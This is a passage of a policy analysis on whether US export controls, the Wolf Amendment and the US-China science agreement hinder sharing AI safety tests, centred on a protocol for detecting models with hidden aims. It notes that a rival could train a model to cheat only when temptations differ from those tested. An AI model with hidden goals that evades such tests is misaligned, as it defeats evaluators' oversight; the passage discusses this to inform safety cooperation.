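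BIS could write a license exception for safety tests without first asking for public comment. It has solved a similar problem before. After BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could lawfully say in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some companies held back. In June 2020 BIS allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the permission to other listed organizations. Those changes led to the current exclusion for standards. The two sides could probably use it today to share a protocol for detecting hidden aims if they were drafting a public standard, but not if they only wanted to compare private tests.

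A license exception for safety tests would have to explicitly include organizations on the Entity List, because license exceptions normally do not apply to them. Otherwise, it would leave out Zhipu and the Beijing Academy, which are among the Chinese developers most worth talking to. BIS would also have to define a safety test narrowly enough that companies could not use the exception to send help with training.

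An agreement between the governments would provide an official list of participants and a promise to keep shared material confidential, both of which the other routes lack. The 1994 agreement used a "sensitive" marking to protect confidentiality. The agreement alone would not authorize a company to send Zhipu anything, so it would work best combined with a BIS exception for the institutions it names. China would have to give matching permission, particularly if its October 2026 proposals on large models take effect.

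The best approach to the hidden-aims protocol is probably to publish the method, exchange the private tasks under an agreement and an exception, and keep the classified version secret. Declassification makes sense only if secret work has found something that public researchers have missed and that the United States wants China to know.

### Funding bans and the science agreement

Even if export law allows an exchange, Congress can stop it by refusing to fund it. Since 2011, annual spending laws have included the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. They can proceed if a law specifically authorizes the work, or if they certify to Congress in advance that it carries no risk of transferring technology or data with security or economic implications, and that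 it will not involve knowingly dealing with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

Unlike an export control, a funding ban applies to the work itself, whatever information is shared. The published version of the protocol needs no license, but the ban could still forbid an official of the White House science office to spend a working day discussing it with Chinese counterparts.

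The Wolf Amendment's ban does not cover the Treasury or the Commerce Department, so Bessent and CAISSI's staff can take part in the dialogue. However, three senior CAISSI officials were reportedly due to move to the White House, and the ban would apply to them if they joined its science office. Congress could also extend the ban to CAISSI by adding a few words to the Commerce Department's funding bill, which already contains the amendment.

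Presidents have not fully accepted the ban. In May 2011 the science office took part in a US-China economic dialogue despite it. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not constitutionally use the ban to stop the president's chosen officials from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the office had broken the law, although the sum involved was only about $3,500. The Justice Department's argument protects talks between officials much better than it protects months of joint testing by government engineers, which is harder to describe as diplomacy.

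The Wolf Amendment has also discouraged contacts that it did not forbid. In 2013, organizers of a conference at a NASA research center rejected Chinese scientists who had applied to attend. Frank Wolf, the amendment's author, wrote to NASA that the law mainly restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and NASA let the scientists reapply. The amendment was not the only cause, because NASA had other restrictions on foreign visitors at the time, but the episode is still a clearer example of people reading a rule too broadly than any available from AI research.

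The US-China science agreement does not cover exchanges of AI testing methods. The two countries first signed it in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024, after letting it lapse that August. The State Department said the renewed agreement excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI. This rules out testing protocols from both governments and companies. Company protocols are also excluded because the agreement covers only basic research between government agencies.

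The exclusion prevents the dialogue from using the science agreement's existing rules on data and intellectual property. It does not make cooperation on AI illegal, but the two countries would have to negotiate new rules for the dialogue. Those negotiations could be slow, since renewing the 45-year-old agreement, which covers much less sensitive subjects, took more than a year.

### Which areas of research are safer to share

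Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical research: mechanisms for verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, infrastructure such as computers and testing software, and evaluations. For each area, they asked whether the work could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than the home country, expose other sensitive information, or give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm.

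Protocols are well suited to cooperation because they consist mostly of common knowledge, and a partner can help draft one without access to anyone's model. The main danger is that countries and companies will use standards bodies to advance their own political interests, as they often do. Bucknall and colleagues count definitions of an AI incident as part of work on protocols, so this work could also benefit the planned warning channel.

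Verification is also fairly well suited to cooperation, because it can be limited to checking a claim that both sides already know about. For example, a government might prove how much computing power it used to train a model without revealing how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. A dishonest partner could still build a flaw into the verification tools that let it fake compliance, so the researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

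Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a rival could also train a dangerous model on a computing cluster meant for safety experiments. Sharing evaluations is risky partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use those methods too. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of dangerous abilities can also give a rival a score to aim for.

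The law sorts the same work quite differently:

| Area | Risk, according to Bucknall and colleagues | Position under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Lower | Free if public or written for a public standard |
| Verification | Lower | Public software is free, but controlled chip technology needs a license |
| Infrastructure | Higher | Public testing software is free, but advanced chips face controls |
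| Evaluations | Higher | Tests of ordinary behavior are mostly free; weapons tests may need a license or be secret |

The rankings match on protocols and differ most on verification. Measuring how a chip was used may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and the United States controls advanced chip technology more tightly than almost anything else in AI. Verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest, therefore includes some of the work that is hardest to do lawfully with China. They acknowledge that hardware work could expose sensitive information. Some designs may avoid the problem by using a separate device that does not depend on the chip's details.

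The rankings also differ over evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues worry about clever prompts that make a model more capable, but export law mostly doesn't cover them, so an American could publish one tomorrow. The law's criteria are easier for a customs lawyer to apply, but they are only loosely related to how much a rival's AI would improve.

The hidden-aims protocol spans two of the four areas. Its rules for how many runs to do and how to count them are a protocol, while its list of the most effective temptations is an evaluation. A rival could most easily misuse the list, for instance to train a model that cheats only when the temptations look different from those in the test. A sensible exchange would start with the counting rules, on which the legal and technical advice agree.

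Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking cannot show which exchange would be most useful. A low-risk protocol that changes nobody's behavior might be less useful than a riskier evaluation that finds a serious flaw. They also say that governments should not avoid the two harder areas.

### Whether the law blocks what both governments want

Opponents of sharing mainly worry that test methods could help Chinese developers build more capable AI, and that the two countries don't trust each other enough. Bessent himself warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. If he is right, even a small gain for Chinese developers could outweigh the benefits of sharing. Lim and Kok note that accusations of AI theft have already damaged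 trust between the two countries.

The other worry is that talks about safety will weaken export controls. Chinese negotiators could ask for better access to chips in return for cooperation, which is easier to propose because the dialogue is part of the trade talks. An exception for safety tests could also widen, because companies would have an incentive to label ordinary training help as safety work.

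Supporters of looser rules answer that the law restricts exchanges that neither government objects to, as Bloomfield and colleagues found in biological testing with friendly countries. The Huawei episode also supports their case, because BIS changed the rules after American engineers became afraid to talk. Supporters can also point out that Americans download many Chinese models. A Chinese laboratory with a better test for hidden aims might catch a problem before a model reaches American users.

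The worry about capability is reasonable for a company's best scenarios for tempting a model to misbehave, but weak for rules for counting results, which any graduate student could reinvent. The worry about controls has not come true so far, and the two governments can evidently talk about safety while restricting computing power. Negotiators kept chips out of the September talks, and the new limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

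The argument that the law prevents sharing is strongest for private exchanges with companies on the Entity List, such as Zhipu. It is much weaker for the lack of visible results in November, because either government could have shared a public protocol without a license. The United States had a new one within days of the summit, when NIST released its draft guide to measuring uplift.

Reluctance and lack of preparation are bigger barriers to the exchange than export controls and secrecy laws. Trump said in September that he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's report on Bessent's speech. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds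 Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies within the same country hesitate too. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 but only "nearly agreed" to stress-test them in 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two governments could use a simple test to find out how much the law restricts the exchange. Each could run the same published protocol on the same downloadable model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and publish how often the model cheated. If the American testers counted 41 out of 500 and the Chinese testers counted 12, for example, engineers could discuss that difference without revealing anything about either side's closed models. Few legal questions would arise until the engineers wanted to explain the difference using unpublished work.
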